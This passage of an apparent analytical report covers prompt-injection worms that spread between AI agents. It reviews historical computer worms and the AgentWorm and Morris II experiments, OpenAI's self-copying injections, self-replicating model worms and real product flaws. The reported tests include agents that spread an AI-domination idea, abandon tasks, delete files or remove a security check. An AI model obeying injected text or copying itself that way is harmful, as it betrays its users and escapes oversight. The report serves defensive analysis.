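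These delays may not reflect how quickly vendors would respond to an attack. The researchers kept the flaws secret, so the vendors had time to test a lasting repair. A vendor that saw thousands of agents being hijacked could block the attacker's message first and repair the underlying weakness later.

The vendor would have to act quickly, though. Suppose each takeover in the million-recipient example is worth $1,000. The attacker recovers the $20,000 fixed cost after about 200,000 recipients. If agents read the messages at a steady pace over ten hours, the vendor has two hours to notice the campaign and stop it before it makes a profit. A repair that takes six weeks would be too late to stop that campaign, but it would prevent the attacker from using the same weakness again. Correlated failure may help the vendor notice the campaign, because thousands of agents suddenly doing the same odd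 thing are easier to spot than a few scattered ones.

Some people run agents on their own computers and have to update them themselves. Experience with ordinary software suggests that many will fall behind. Geer and colleagues counted a mandatory Windows patch about every six days in 2003. They found that the people who didn't keep up included many ordinary users, who didn't understand or care about the patches, and operators of critical systems, who feared that a patch would break something. The Slammer worm exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier.

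Suppose owners of self-hosted agents updated the same share of the remaining vulnerable agents each month and took six months to reach 90 percent, roughly the pace in the patching research that Allodi and colleagues cited. About 68 percent of the agents would still be vulnerable a month after the fix came out, and an attacker could keep using the old message for months. Automatic updates would shorten this period. Many self-hosted agents use a hosted model, whose developer could also shorten it by improving the model. But the developer cannot repair the software that gives the agent its tools and permissions.

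CyberCube's *Reducing Cyber Catastrophe Risk* roughly compares repair and diversity as ways to reduce losses from conventional attacks. In the company's model, good patching, separated networks and reliable backups together reduce losses from extreme events by up to 57 percent. Spreading an insurer's customers across more regions, industries and technologies reduces potential losses by up to 42 percent. Both figures come from a company that sells such models, and neither covers hijacked assistants.

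Central control can also spread a vendor's mistake to every user. An update can make a model more likely to follow malicious instructions, as Anthropic's warning about Opus 5.5 shows. Users of a hosted assistant receive such a change as quickly as they would a fix, and usually can't refuse it.

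## How fast earlier computer worms spread and what limited them

In the campaigns described so far, the attacker has to send a message to every target or post it where the targets will read it. A worm removes most of this work because each computer it infects infects others. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, defines a worm as a program that runs by itself and can copy a fully working version of itself to other machines. A virus has to attach itself to another program and does nothing until someone runs that program.

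### How a worm grows

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the growth of a worm with the logistic equation, which also describes some epidemics:

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, t is time in hours, and K is the number of new victims that each infected machine finds per hour at the start. Growth depends on a because every infected machine searches for victims, and on 1 − a because finding a machine that already has the worm does not add an infection.

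The table shows what happens to 100,000 vulnerable machines if one of them has the worm at the start and K is 1.8.

| Hours | Infected machines | New victims per infected machine per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 37 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1,320 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 32,900 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 94,700 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 99,850 | less than 0.01 |

For the first four hours, the number of infected machines grows almost exponentially, doubling about every 23 minutes, but by then the worm has infected only about 1 percent of the machines. Less than two and a half hours later, it has infected half of them. Its spread then slows because most of the machines it finds are already infected.

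In this model, an infected machine stays infected forever. Real machines crash or their owners clean them, so a worm can die out. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections each infected machine causes before it stops spreading the worm. If a machine finds 1.8 victims an hour and spreads the worm for ten hours, R is 18 at the start. If R is below one, each generation of infections is smaller than the last and the worm disappears. At 1.8 victims an hour, defenders would have to clean the average machine within about 33 minutes to keep R below one.

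### Morris and Code Red

Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the first worm to cause widespread trouble on November 2, 1988. The internet then had about 60,000 computers, and Spafford puts the number affected at 3,000 to 6,000. The US Congress's audit agency (GAO 1989) traced the popular figure of 6,000 to an estimate that the worm had infected 10 percent of MIT's machines, a rate someone then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

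The worm ran on only two makes of computer with one family of operating systems, so most of the internet was immune. It also kept reinfecting the same machines until they were too overloaded to do anything else, so administrators noticed it within hours. Researchers at Berkeley had a first set of countermeasures by five the next morning, but the worm had slowed the network that people needed to spread the news. Spafford sent out a warning at 8:18 a.m. that reached the University of Maryland at nine that evening. Even so, most sites were free of the worm after two days.

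Morris spent some time programming his worm, and a Harvard researcher estimated that it cost everyone else between $100,000 and $10 million. Morris earned nothing from it and received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,500 fine.

Code Red, in July 2001, attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that Microsoft had fixed on June 26. The first version caused little damage because a bug made every copy try the same list of addresses. A week later someone released a version without the bug. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy) reports that it infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours on July 19, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. This was the largest outbreak so far, and it took only a small correction to an existing program, so the extra fixed cost must have been tiny.

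Counts like this can be too high because researchers count internet addresses, and many computers change theirs. In the first half of August, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. The July figure should be much closer to the true number of machines because it covers a single day. Moore and colleagues also cite a cost of $2.6 billion for Code Red and its successors. That is more than $7,000 for each machine infected on July 19, which seems too high even if the later outbreaks infected many other machines.

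Code Red stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to, and started again on August 1. This gave owners 11 days to install the patch, and heavy news coverage urged them to do so. Moore and colleagues checked 10,000 of the infected machines each day and found that only about 32 percent had the patch before the second outbreak. The share then rose to 64 percent. Staniford and colleagues had inferred a faster response from the worm's growth rate, K, which fell from 1.8 to 0.7 between the two outbreaks. That drop would mean that over 60 percent of the vulnerable machines could no longer be infected. The direct survey is better evidence on patching, because some of those machines may have been switched off or blocked instead.

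Many owners probably didn't know they were at risk. The number of infected machines rose at about eight each morning, local time, and fell in the evening. Companies don't usually switch off their web servers at night, so these were probably office computers running the server software without their users' knowledge.

### A forecast and its test

Code Red spread slowly enough for people to follow it during the day. Staniford and colleagues argued in 2002 that this was luck, and that a better-designed worm could infect most or all vulnerable machines in between a few minutes and an hour. They thought it might need only tens of seconds with enough preparation, and that no human response would be fast enough to matter. They also thought it reasonable to expect an attacker to gain control of a million machines, or even ten million.

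Slammer confirmed the forecast about speed on January 25, 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. It gives Code Red's doubling time as about 37 minutes, which makes Slammer about 260 times as fast. The curve in the 2002 paper implies a doubling time of 23 minutes for Code Red, which would make Slammer about 160 times as fast.

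The Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 machines, more than 90 percent of those it could reach, within ten minutes. Defenders would have had to clean the average machine in about 12 seconds to keep each infection in the first minute from causing, on average, one or more new ones. Many networks began to block the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved congestion but saved almost no machines. Slammer slowed mainly because its own copies were competing for the same network capacity after three minutes.

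Slammer did not bear out the forecast about size. It probably infected fewer machines than Code Red, because fewer ran the vulnerable database software. It caused flight cancellations and cash machine failures, but it had no code to steal or destroy anything, so its author made no money from it.

Moore and colleagues also noted that attackers had tended to ignore software with fewer than about 20,000 users online, because a worm took too long to find them. They concluded that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a group of that size in under an hour.

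Witty did almost exactly this 14 months later. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) estimates that it infected at most 12,000 machines and peaked in about 45 minutes. All the infected machines ran firewall products from one company, Internet Security Systems, so their owners had taken trouble over security. The worm appeared one day after the company announced the flaw and released a fix, so even careful owners had very little time to install it.

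Witty also damaged the disks of the machines it infected, whereas a thief would have had good reason to keep them running. Half of the machines had stopped spreading the worm after 12 hours, and Shannon and Moore believe this was largely because they had crashed.

### Why large worms became rarer

Outbreaks on this scale became less common after 2004. Several things changed at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

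Software makers began to ship safer defaults. Spafford complained in 2003 that a standard Windows installation ran several network services that most people never used, while Apple's Mac OS X started with none. Shannon and Moore thought it unwise to expect every computer owner to be a security expert, and wanted protection that did not depend on users. In August 2004, Microsoft released a large update to Windows XP that turned on a firewall by default and urged users to accept automatic updates. Home routers, which were becoming more common, also blocked most unrequested connections.

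Defaults matter because partial protection does little to stop a worm. If each infected machine initially infects 18 others on average (R = 18), protecting half of all machines lowers R to 9, and the worm still reaches nearly all the rest. Protecting 95 percent lowers R to 0.9, and the worm dies out. Protection that is on by default can reach that level, but voluntary patching seldom does, as the response to Code Red showed.

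Criminals also had less use for noisy worms once they were working for money. Shannon and Moore warned in 2004 that botnets, networks of hijacked machines under one person's control, were a more sinister threat because they were stealthier and their operators could change what they did. A hijacked machine earns money only while its rightful owner leaves it alone. Code Red's second outbreak doubled the share of patched machines, which would leave a botnet operator with fewer machines to hijack and rent out. The shift away from noisy worms also fits the work-averse attacker that Allodi and colleagues described.

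The decline was uneven. Conficker infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, although Microsoft had released a patch about a month before it appeared. Old worms can also come back. The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026) reports that revived Retadup servers were distributing CoffeeLoader, a different malicious program, in November.

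### WannaCry and NotPetya

Two outbreaks in 2017 showed that large, fast worms were still possible. One of them, WannaCry, began to spread on May 12, encrypting files and demanding $300 or more in bitcoin. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. Its creators had little need to buy an exploit, because they used one that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published in April. Microsoft had released a patch for the vulnerability in March.

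Within hours of the WannaCry outbreak, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address that the worm checked before running. This turned out to switch most copies off, which cut the worm's spread short.

By August, victims had paid about $140,000, a very small sum for such a disruptive attack. That is roughly 70 cents per infected computer, several times the 10 to 18 cents that criminals once paid for access to a machine. At that rate, an attacker with the $20,000 fixed cost from the earlier example would break even after infecting about 29,000 machines. A worm can therefore make money even when the average victim brings in almost nothing.

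NotPetya followed on June 27. Its makers broke into the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program, so companies received the worm through a software update. Inside a company, it could also use stolen passwords to infect machines that had the patch. A White House estimate put the damage at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no working way to recover their files. The profit formula is of little use for understanding attackers like these, who were apparently not after money.

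### What spreading does to the profit

In the earlier example, a message to a million recipients leads to 100 takeovers and costs $20,100. Suppose each takeover now causes an average of R more. If R is below one and plenty of targets remain, the total number of takeovers is 100/(1 − R), and the attacker still pays $20,100.

| Reproduction number | Total takeovers | Break-even gain per takeover |
|---|---|---|
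| 0 | 100 | $201 |
| 0.5 | 200 | $101 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | $20 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | $2 |

Above one, the first 100 takeovers hardly matter. The attack grows until it runs out of targets or somebody stops it.

Spread saves the attacker only a modest amount of money, because email is so cheap. The attacker could also get 10,000 takeovers without any spread by writing to 100 million people instead of one million, for an extra $9,900. Spread is worth much more when the attacker cannot reach those people directly, for instance because mail filters block bulk messages from strangers. Messages that could copy themselves from agent to agent would arrive from people the recipients know.

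An attacker could also gain more from a worm that spread widely if the infected machines searched their own files for valuable data. Staniford and colleagues pointed out in 2002 that someone who controlled a million computers could use keywords to search them all for passwords, card numbers and archived email, though a keyword search finds much less than a language model can.

A worm attracts attention and leaves evidence in many places. Freedom to Tinker describes how researchers worked out, with some precision, which machine had infected which as the Witty worm spread. They used records from a block of internet addresses with no computers behind them, where any traffic was either a mistake or sent to a random address.

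Speed helps an attacker take over machines before defenders can react, but it helps much less with making money. Slammer infected most of its victims within ten minutes. WannaCry's victims had three days to pay before the ransom doubled, and in that time many heard that paying often did not bring the files back.

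## Messages that copy themselves from agent to agent

A hostile instruction could spread between agents as plain text, whereas Code Red and Slammer spread by running code on the machines they reached. Agents write emails, documents and chat messages that other people's agents then read. If a hijacked agent includes the instruction in what it writes, the next agent to read it may obey and pass it on again, without the attacker having to send another message.

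A copied instruction keeps spreading only if other people's agents read it and follow it. If the hijacked agent writes to someone who has no assistant, the instruction goes no further.

In March 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi gave the first laboratory demonstration of a message that copies itself between email assistants, which they called Morris II after the 1988 Morris worm. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWorm* that those assistants were simplified and ran in an artificial setting, and that Morris II never gained lasting control of them. They wanted to test the idea on software that people use.

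### AgentWorm in the laboratory

They chose OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers to run an agent. It connects to more than 50 messaging services, and its owner decides which language model it uses. Over 40,000 copies were active in April 2026.

Zhang and colleagues ran several unmodified copies on one machine in an isolated network, connected by a simulated chat channel. They infected the first agent by hand and then left it to infect the next one. A trial counted as a success only if the instruction survived a restart of the second agent, and that agent carried out a harmful task and passed the instruction on during a later, ordinary conversation.

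The researchers tested every combination of five models, three delivery routes and three harmful tasks 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials. The attack succeeded in 63 percent of trials. The success rate ranged from 51 to 82 percent by route and varied more widely by model.

| Model | Success on the first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
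| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |
| Average | 46% | 63% |

The infected agent could make up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns of conversation. Unlike a mass mailer, an infected agent in a shared chat can keep talking. The extra attempts helped less than they would have if each had an equal, independent chance of success. Against GLM-5, a 48 percent chance per attempt would give 86 percent within three, but the actual figure was 56 percent. This is probably in part because some combinations of route and task were much harder than others, with success rates against GLM-5 ranging from 16 to 92 percent.

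These success rates are far higher than those in the Gray Swan contests. In the Arena, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8 percent of the time, while AgentWorm succeeded in 40 percent of trials on Kimi K2's successor. Arena participants could send only one message and usually had to hide the attack from the user. Zhang and colleagues designed their attack for one program, whose default settings give the agent wide powers, and let the infected agent argue with its target. Both sets of figures may be right, but neither can be used in place of the other.

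Hermes Agent, a separate program with more built-in checks, shared OpenClaw's weakness. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to it, the attack succeeded in 57 percent of 60 trials. The comparable figure for OpenClaw was 91 percent.

In another experiment, the worm travelled from agent to agent in 90 chains, each capped at five hops. Chains averaged between 3.0 and 4.8 hops, depending on the route. Some broke because the models reworded the message, making it less effective each time.

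Because of the cap, nobody knows how long the best chains would have become. On the most successful route, each hop worked 96 percent of the time. At that rate, an uncapped chain would average 24 successful hops. The least successful route had a 74 percent rate, which would give an average of about three. But the chains seem to have run on Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models. A real chain would pass through agents with different models and settings, and could break at the first well-defended one.

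### A projection for 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues then projected how the worm would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. In each cycle, or round of contact, every infected agent meets five others and infects them at the rate measured in the laboratory. Owners clean a fixed share of the infected agents, either 5 or 50 percent, and a cleaned agent can catch the worm again.

Let m be the number of contacts per cycle, s the success rate and γ the share of infected agents that owners clean. Early in an outbreak, one infected agent becomes 1 + m·s agents during a cycle, and a share 1 − γ of them escapes cleaning. The outbreak grows only if

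(1 + m·s) · (1 − γ) > 1

or, put another way, if m·s is greater than γ/(1 − γ). When owners clean half of the infected agents each cycle, the right-hand side equals one, so spread stops once contacts times success rate falls below one. When they clean only 5 percent, it is about 0.053. The worm then keeps going if every 19 infected agents add just one more per cycle.

Above that threshold, the outbreak levels off when new infections balance the cleaning. The share of agents infected at that point is

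1 − ln(1/(1 − γ)) / ln(1 + m·s)

The first two rows of the next table use the highest and lowest success rates that Zhang and colleagues measured. The other rows apply their formula to lower rates, still with five contacts per cycle.

| Success rate | Infected agents, 5% cleaned per cycle | Infected agents, 50% cleaned per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 38,800 | 23,200 |
| 40% | 38,100 | 14,800 |
| 20% | 37,000 | 0 |
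| 5% | 30,800 | 0 |
| 2% | 18,500 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that cleaning agents more often cannot prevent an outbreak on this scale. That is true of the success rates they measured, but cleaning half of the infected agents each cycle would prevent one if the success rate were below 20 percent. At a success rate of 0.5 percent, the worm dies out even if owners clean only 5 percent, because the number of infected agents shrinks by almost 3 percent per cycle.

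A lower success rate also gives defenders more time. If they clean 5 percent of infected agents each cycle, a worm that succeeds 84 percent of the time grows from one agent to 1,000 in four or five cycles, while one that succeeds 2 percent of the time takes more than 150 cycles.

The result for a thief is close to all or nothing. If the worm infects 38,100 agents, the thief needs about 52 cents from each to recover the $20,000 fixed cost from the earlier example, less than the roughly 70 cents per computer that WannaCry collected. If the success rate is just below the threshold, the worm infects a few agents and disappears, and the thief loses almost the whole $20,000.

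### What the projection leaves out

All five models have downloadable weights, and none comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The choice was reasonable for OpenClaw, since four were among the ten models its users ran most through one popular marketplace, but it leaves out the most robust models. In the Arena, 0.5 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, and at that rate the worm would die out in every version of the projection.

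Mixing models gives limited protection. Suppose some owners switch to a model on which the worm works 0.5 percent of the time, while it still works 63 percent of the time on everyone else's. If owners clean half of the infected agents each cycle, about 69 percent of owners would have to switch before the worm died out. If they clean only 5 percent, about 99 percent would have to switch.

The 0.5 percent rate may also underestimate a worm's success rate, because a worm spreads one message that has already worked at least once. In the Arena reruns, such messages worked on Opus 4.5 at least half the time. With five contacts per cycle, a 50 percent success rate would be far above the threshold. But those reruns repeated the same task, while a worm would reach agents that are working on different tasks.

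The assumption about contacts favours the worm more clearly. In the projection, an infected agent meets five agents picked at random from the whole population in every cycle. Real agents mostly deal with the same colleagues and group chats. If six agents talk only to each other, the worm can infect all six but cannot spread further. Zhang and colleagues tried other numbers of contacts and found that, at the average success rate, the worm dies out with one contact per cycle and 50 percent cleaning.

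A worm can also benefit when some agents have many more contacts than others. An agent that answers mail for a whole department, or posts in a channel with thousands of members, may pass the message to far more than five others. Epidemiologists see the same pattern in diseases where a few people cause most of the infections. With an average of five contacts per agent, a worm could therefore cause either a string of small outbreaks or a fast one that spreads through the busiest agents.

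The projection also keeps an agent's chance of infection the same after it has resisted the worm in an earlier cycle. The results for repeated attempts suggest that this chance should fall, since only about 15 percent of the GLM-5 trials in which the first attempt failed succeeded on a later one. If resistance also carries over between cycles, the outbreak should level off with fewer agents infected.

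The projection also assumes that nobody issues a fix. If cleaning an agent made it immune as well, the outbreak would eventually run out of agents to infect, but perhaps too late to protect most of them. With 50 percent cleaning and the success rate for Kimi-K2.5, each infected agent would infect about two others at first. In the standard epidemic model with lasting immunity, a disease with that reproduction number infects roughly 80 percent of the population before it ends. A fix that reached every agent at once would work much better, but OpenClaw users have to update their own copies.

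Zhang and colleagues expect the worm to spread more slowly outside the laboratory. Real channels are full of other messages, people may notice an odd request, some owners change the default settings, and messaging services may cut off or filter the text. The worm also failed completely when the agent's tools ran in an isolated container, but none of the 50 saved or active configurations that Zhang and colleagues found online used one.

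### Most people's contacts have no agent

The projection describes an environment where every contact is an agent with risky default settings. An infected office assistant would write mostly to people who have no such agent. In the profit formula's terms, the reproduction number is roughly the number of people who receive a copy from each hijacked agent, multiplied by the exposure, x, and the takeover rate, p. The true number may be lower, because an agent can follow the rest of an instruction but fail to copy it.

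The next table shows how many people each hijacked agent would have to reach, before its owner or the vendor stopped it, for the reproduction number to be one.

| Exposure (x) | Takeover rate (p) | Recipients needed per hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 6% | 1% | 1,667 |
| 6% | 50% | 33 |
| 50% | 1% | 200 |
| 50% | 10% | 20 |

The first row uses the values from the earlier example with a million recipients. Few people's assistants could send 10,000 emails without anyone noticing. If each hijacked assistant sent 50, the reproduction number would be 0.005, and takeovers in that example would rise from 100 to 100.5.

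The 6 percent rows apply if the recipients are typical Microsoft 365 customers, about 6 percent of whom have a paid Copilot seat, and if every one of those Copilot assistants is exposed. That favors the attacker, but a message that works 1 percent of the time would still have to reach more than 1,600 people from each hijacked agent to keep spreading.

Exposure might be 50 percent or more inside a single company that gives everyone the same assistant, with the same access to shared mail and files. A message that works one time in ten would then need only 20 recipients, which could be one mailing list. At current levels of use, an outbreak inside one organisation is much easier to imagine than one that crosses the internet. The first kind could suit an extortionist looking for one victim able to pay a large sum.

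Exposure will rise as more people use agents, and doubling it halves the number of recipients a worm needs in order to spread. Even if attackers improve nothing, a worm that would die out today could spread in a few years unless takeover rates fall at least as fast as exposure rises.

### Ideas that spread by persuasion

In *Mind Viruses* (August 2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied texts that spread because agents adopt an idea and recommend it to others. In one of their two simulations, six agents shared a programming project, and one started out infected. In the other, agents met briefly in a chain and lost their working memory between meetings. An automated search produced texts that spread well.

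In the programming project, each agent kept a file of notes for later use. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted an agent as infected only if another language model judged that these notes clearly argued for the idea at the end of the run. This test is strict because an agent that only discussed the idea would not count as infected.

Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Where it spread, it could affect more than the agents' notes. In one run, infected agents stopped working on their programming task.

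The layout of the network also affected the spread. When the first agent could reach only one other, which could reach the rest, far fewer agents were infected because the text usually failed at the second step. This is another reason to doubt projections in which every agent can meet every other. However, the texts were found by searching in a fully connected group, and they might have done better if the search had used the restricted network.

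The blog post *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other* reports that a short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost completely immune to them. The test used more than 150 texts against Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond one hop. If those were 150 independent trials, the true rate of spread beyond one hop could still be as high as about 2 percent. Haiku 4.5 had also resisted the harmful idea without a warning, so the result may not carry over to weaker models.

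The results for warnings in AgentWorm are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues tested three levels of written security instructions, taken from advice OpenClaw users give each other. General caution lowered the worm's success rate across four models from 65 to 55 percent. The most specific instructions, which told the agent to refuse the kind of change the worm needed, lowered it to 37 percent. At that rate, if each infected agent contacted five others per cycle, the worm would still spread even if owners cleaned half of the infected agents every cycle.

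The two studies used different models and different kinds of message, so their results don't contradict each other. Adding a warning takes almost no effort, but one that protects Haiku 4.5 from a persuasive essay may do little to protect another model from a message that looks like an ordinary work request.

Papadopoulos and colleagues call the threat real but currently limited. The texts took considerable computing power to produce, often failed on other models, and were easy to defend against. The researchers expect these defenses to be tested harder as groups of agents grow. The study was done entirely in simulations, so it is not evidence that anyone has used such a text in the real world.

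### Copies in OpenAI's tests

A month later, OpenAI disclosed a similar finding about its own models. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that GPT-Red, the company's automated system for finding weaknesses, produced messages that made an agent do something harmful and also copy the message into its emails, files or workplace chat posts. In one of OpenAI's examples, the agent also deleted a folder of reports, and in another it removed a security check.

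Most tests used research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and one used GPT-5.5. OpenAI made the discovery on June 27 and published it on September 25. It said it had seen no effect outside the simulated tools its models used in training and testing.

OpenAI's published examples show one agent copying a message, but not a second agent reading the copy and passing it on, so they don't establish the reproduction number. Even if a company's models copied such a message nine times out of ten, the worm would die out if few recipients had an exposed agent.

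OpenAI said it published because the attack was novel, although Morris II had shown self-copying messages two years earlier. An automated tester produced OpenAI's examples, which is the more interesting news. OpenAI says it will now train GPT-Red to look for self-copying deliberately, which suggests that this was not an explicit goal before. If so, software built to find ordinary injections can find self-copying ones without being directed to, and a criminal would not need a separate research project to get one. OpenAI plans to use the same search to generate examples for training models to resist them.

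### Worms that carry their own model

News reports also use "AI worm" for a program that carries a language model and uses it to break into computers. Because this kind of worm attacks devices, it can harm people who do not use an assistant, and a model that ignores hostile emails does not protect them. It also copies itself, but it belongs with the criminals' own AI tools.

Researchers published a prototype worm on June 2, 2026. According to Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, they used models that anyone can download and kept the worm in a laboratory network with no connection to the internet. Older worms carried a fixed list of attacks, while the prototype could examine each machine and work out how to attack it. It ran its model on the more powerful machines it had infected and used them to process requests from the weaker ones, so an attacker would pay for very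 little of the computing, much as with a hijacked assistant.

In August, Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, put the overall success rate for a full attack by an AI worm at roughly 37 percent. At that rate, the worm's reproduction number exceeds one if it attacks at least three machines from each one it infects. The figure comes from an experiment, and ordinary networks may have fewer machines with a weakness the model can find.

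In Anthropic's October paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether a worm of this kind could run on cheap household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. Small models have up to about 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

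Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps needed to copy themselves, but made mistakes when doing all the steps in a row. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman calculated that small models would reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small self-copying models might be possible soon afterwards.

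According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics replied that the experiments were simplified, that the controlling model did not run on the devices, and that nothing in the experiments amounted to self-replication. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that their tests were simplified and that small models still fail at the full task. Their warning is a forecast that depends on small models continuing to improve and on the real task being no harder than the test. They did not report a worm of this kind outside the laboratory.

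They expect such a worm to spread slowly, taking days to double the number of infected devices. If it doubled every three days, it would take about 50 days to grow from one device to 100,000. Slammer, which initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, would have taken less than three minutes at that pace. To stop the slower worm, defenders would have to clean or disconnect infected devices within just over four days on average. That is plenty of time for an office server, but the owner of a cheap television box may never learn that it is infected.

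## What attackers have been seen doing

The self-copying messages in those studies spread only in simulations and laboratory networks. Public evidence from outside the laboratory consists of flaws that researchers have demonstrated in real products, hostile text that surveys have found on the web, and attacks with confirmed victims.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, states that two campaigns against agents caused financial losses. Zscaler, the security company that discovered the campaigns, describes hostile websites and its own tests in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, but does not mention any victims.

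### Flaws in real products

EchoLeak, which Aim Labs made public in June 2025, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It let an outsider extract sensitive data from the Microsoft services connected to a user's assistant without the user having to click on anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything.

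Varonis has since found three more flaws in versions of Copilot. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) covers the first, The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) the second, and the United Nations University the third. The table compares them with EchoLeak and with a flaw in Grok, xAI's assistant.

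| Product | What an attacker could get | What the user had to do | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Data from connected Microsoft services | Nothing unusual | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Copilot, consumer version | Name, location, details of past chats | Click a link | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Copilot Enterprise Search | Emails, calendar details, files | Click a link | | By mid-June 2026 |
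| Copilot, consumer version | Lasting influence over later answers | Ask about a web page | December 2025 | August 2026 |
| Grok | Name, rough location, subscription, past chats | Ask about a web page | June 2026 | Not by August 25 |

Of these five flaws, only the one in Grok was still unfixed when it became public. The security company Adversa reported it on June 3. According to Cyber Security News, xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and did not answer two more messages in August. Ars Technica (2026) found that Grok was still leaking data on August 20. Five days later, Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) reported that xAI had still not acted. According to Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, xAI had also closed earlier reports of leaks as merely "Informational".

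Adversa's attack worked in about 40 percent of some 20 attempts, without any warning to the user. With so few attempts, the true rate could be from about 20 to 65 percent, but success rates for attacks on live products are rarely published. If a message took over 40 percent of exposed agents in the example with a million recipients, the attacker would have 4,000 takeovers and need only $5 from each. But the data that leaked from Grok were mostly conversations, and a thief would probably struggle to make even $5 from the average person's chats.

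Researchers and vendors seldom publish how many people a flaw exposed. For the June flaw in Copilot Enterprise Search, the upper limit is probably the 30 million paid seats that Microsoft announced the following month. Grok has less than 5 percent of the market in Sensor Tower's data. In both cases, fewer people were actually at risk, because an attacker also had to get each user to click a link or ask about a hostile page.

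Other vendors' products have had similar problems. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in about ten days in July. One of them, Manifold Security, found that another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, this happened silently. The attacker would first have to persuade people to install a hostile extension, which is much harder than sending them an email.

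In May, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) described how an injected message could make Cowork leak a user's files. In August, a team showed that the business version of Copilot could leak a password from the user's inbox. *The Summer of Johann*, also by Willison, lists flaws in the coding agents Cursor, Amp and Devin that a researcher had published on successive days a year earlier.

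So an attacker who looks for a way in will probably find one. None of these disclosures shows that a criminal found the flaw first, and Cyber Security News knew of no reported abuse of the Grok flaw.

### Hostile text on web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the most complete count. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injected instructions. Many matches came from articles and tutorials about prompt injection, so they checked the matches and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts, which are roughly separate websites.

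Khodayari and colleagues added examples from two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. Only 13 were meant to obtain data, which was the AI system's own standing instructions in nine cases and secrets in the other four. Some injections had more than one aim. About 58 percent were meant to disrupt an AI system or make it produce nonsense, 27 percent to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, 20 percent to expose automated visitors, and about 10 percent to promote a product, a website or a job candidate.

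Those 13 injections were on ten pages. Even if all ten came from the archive, that is one page in 120 million.

Website owners wrote about 81 percent of the injections in the archive, on their own sites, and visitors added less than 2 percent, for instance in comments. Many of these owners are better described as defending their work from AI companies than as attacking anyone.

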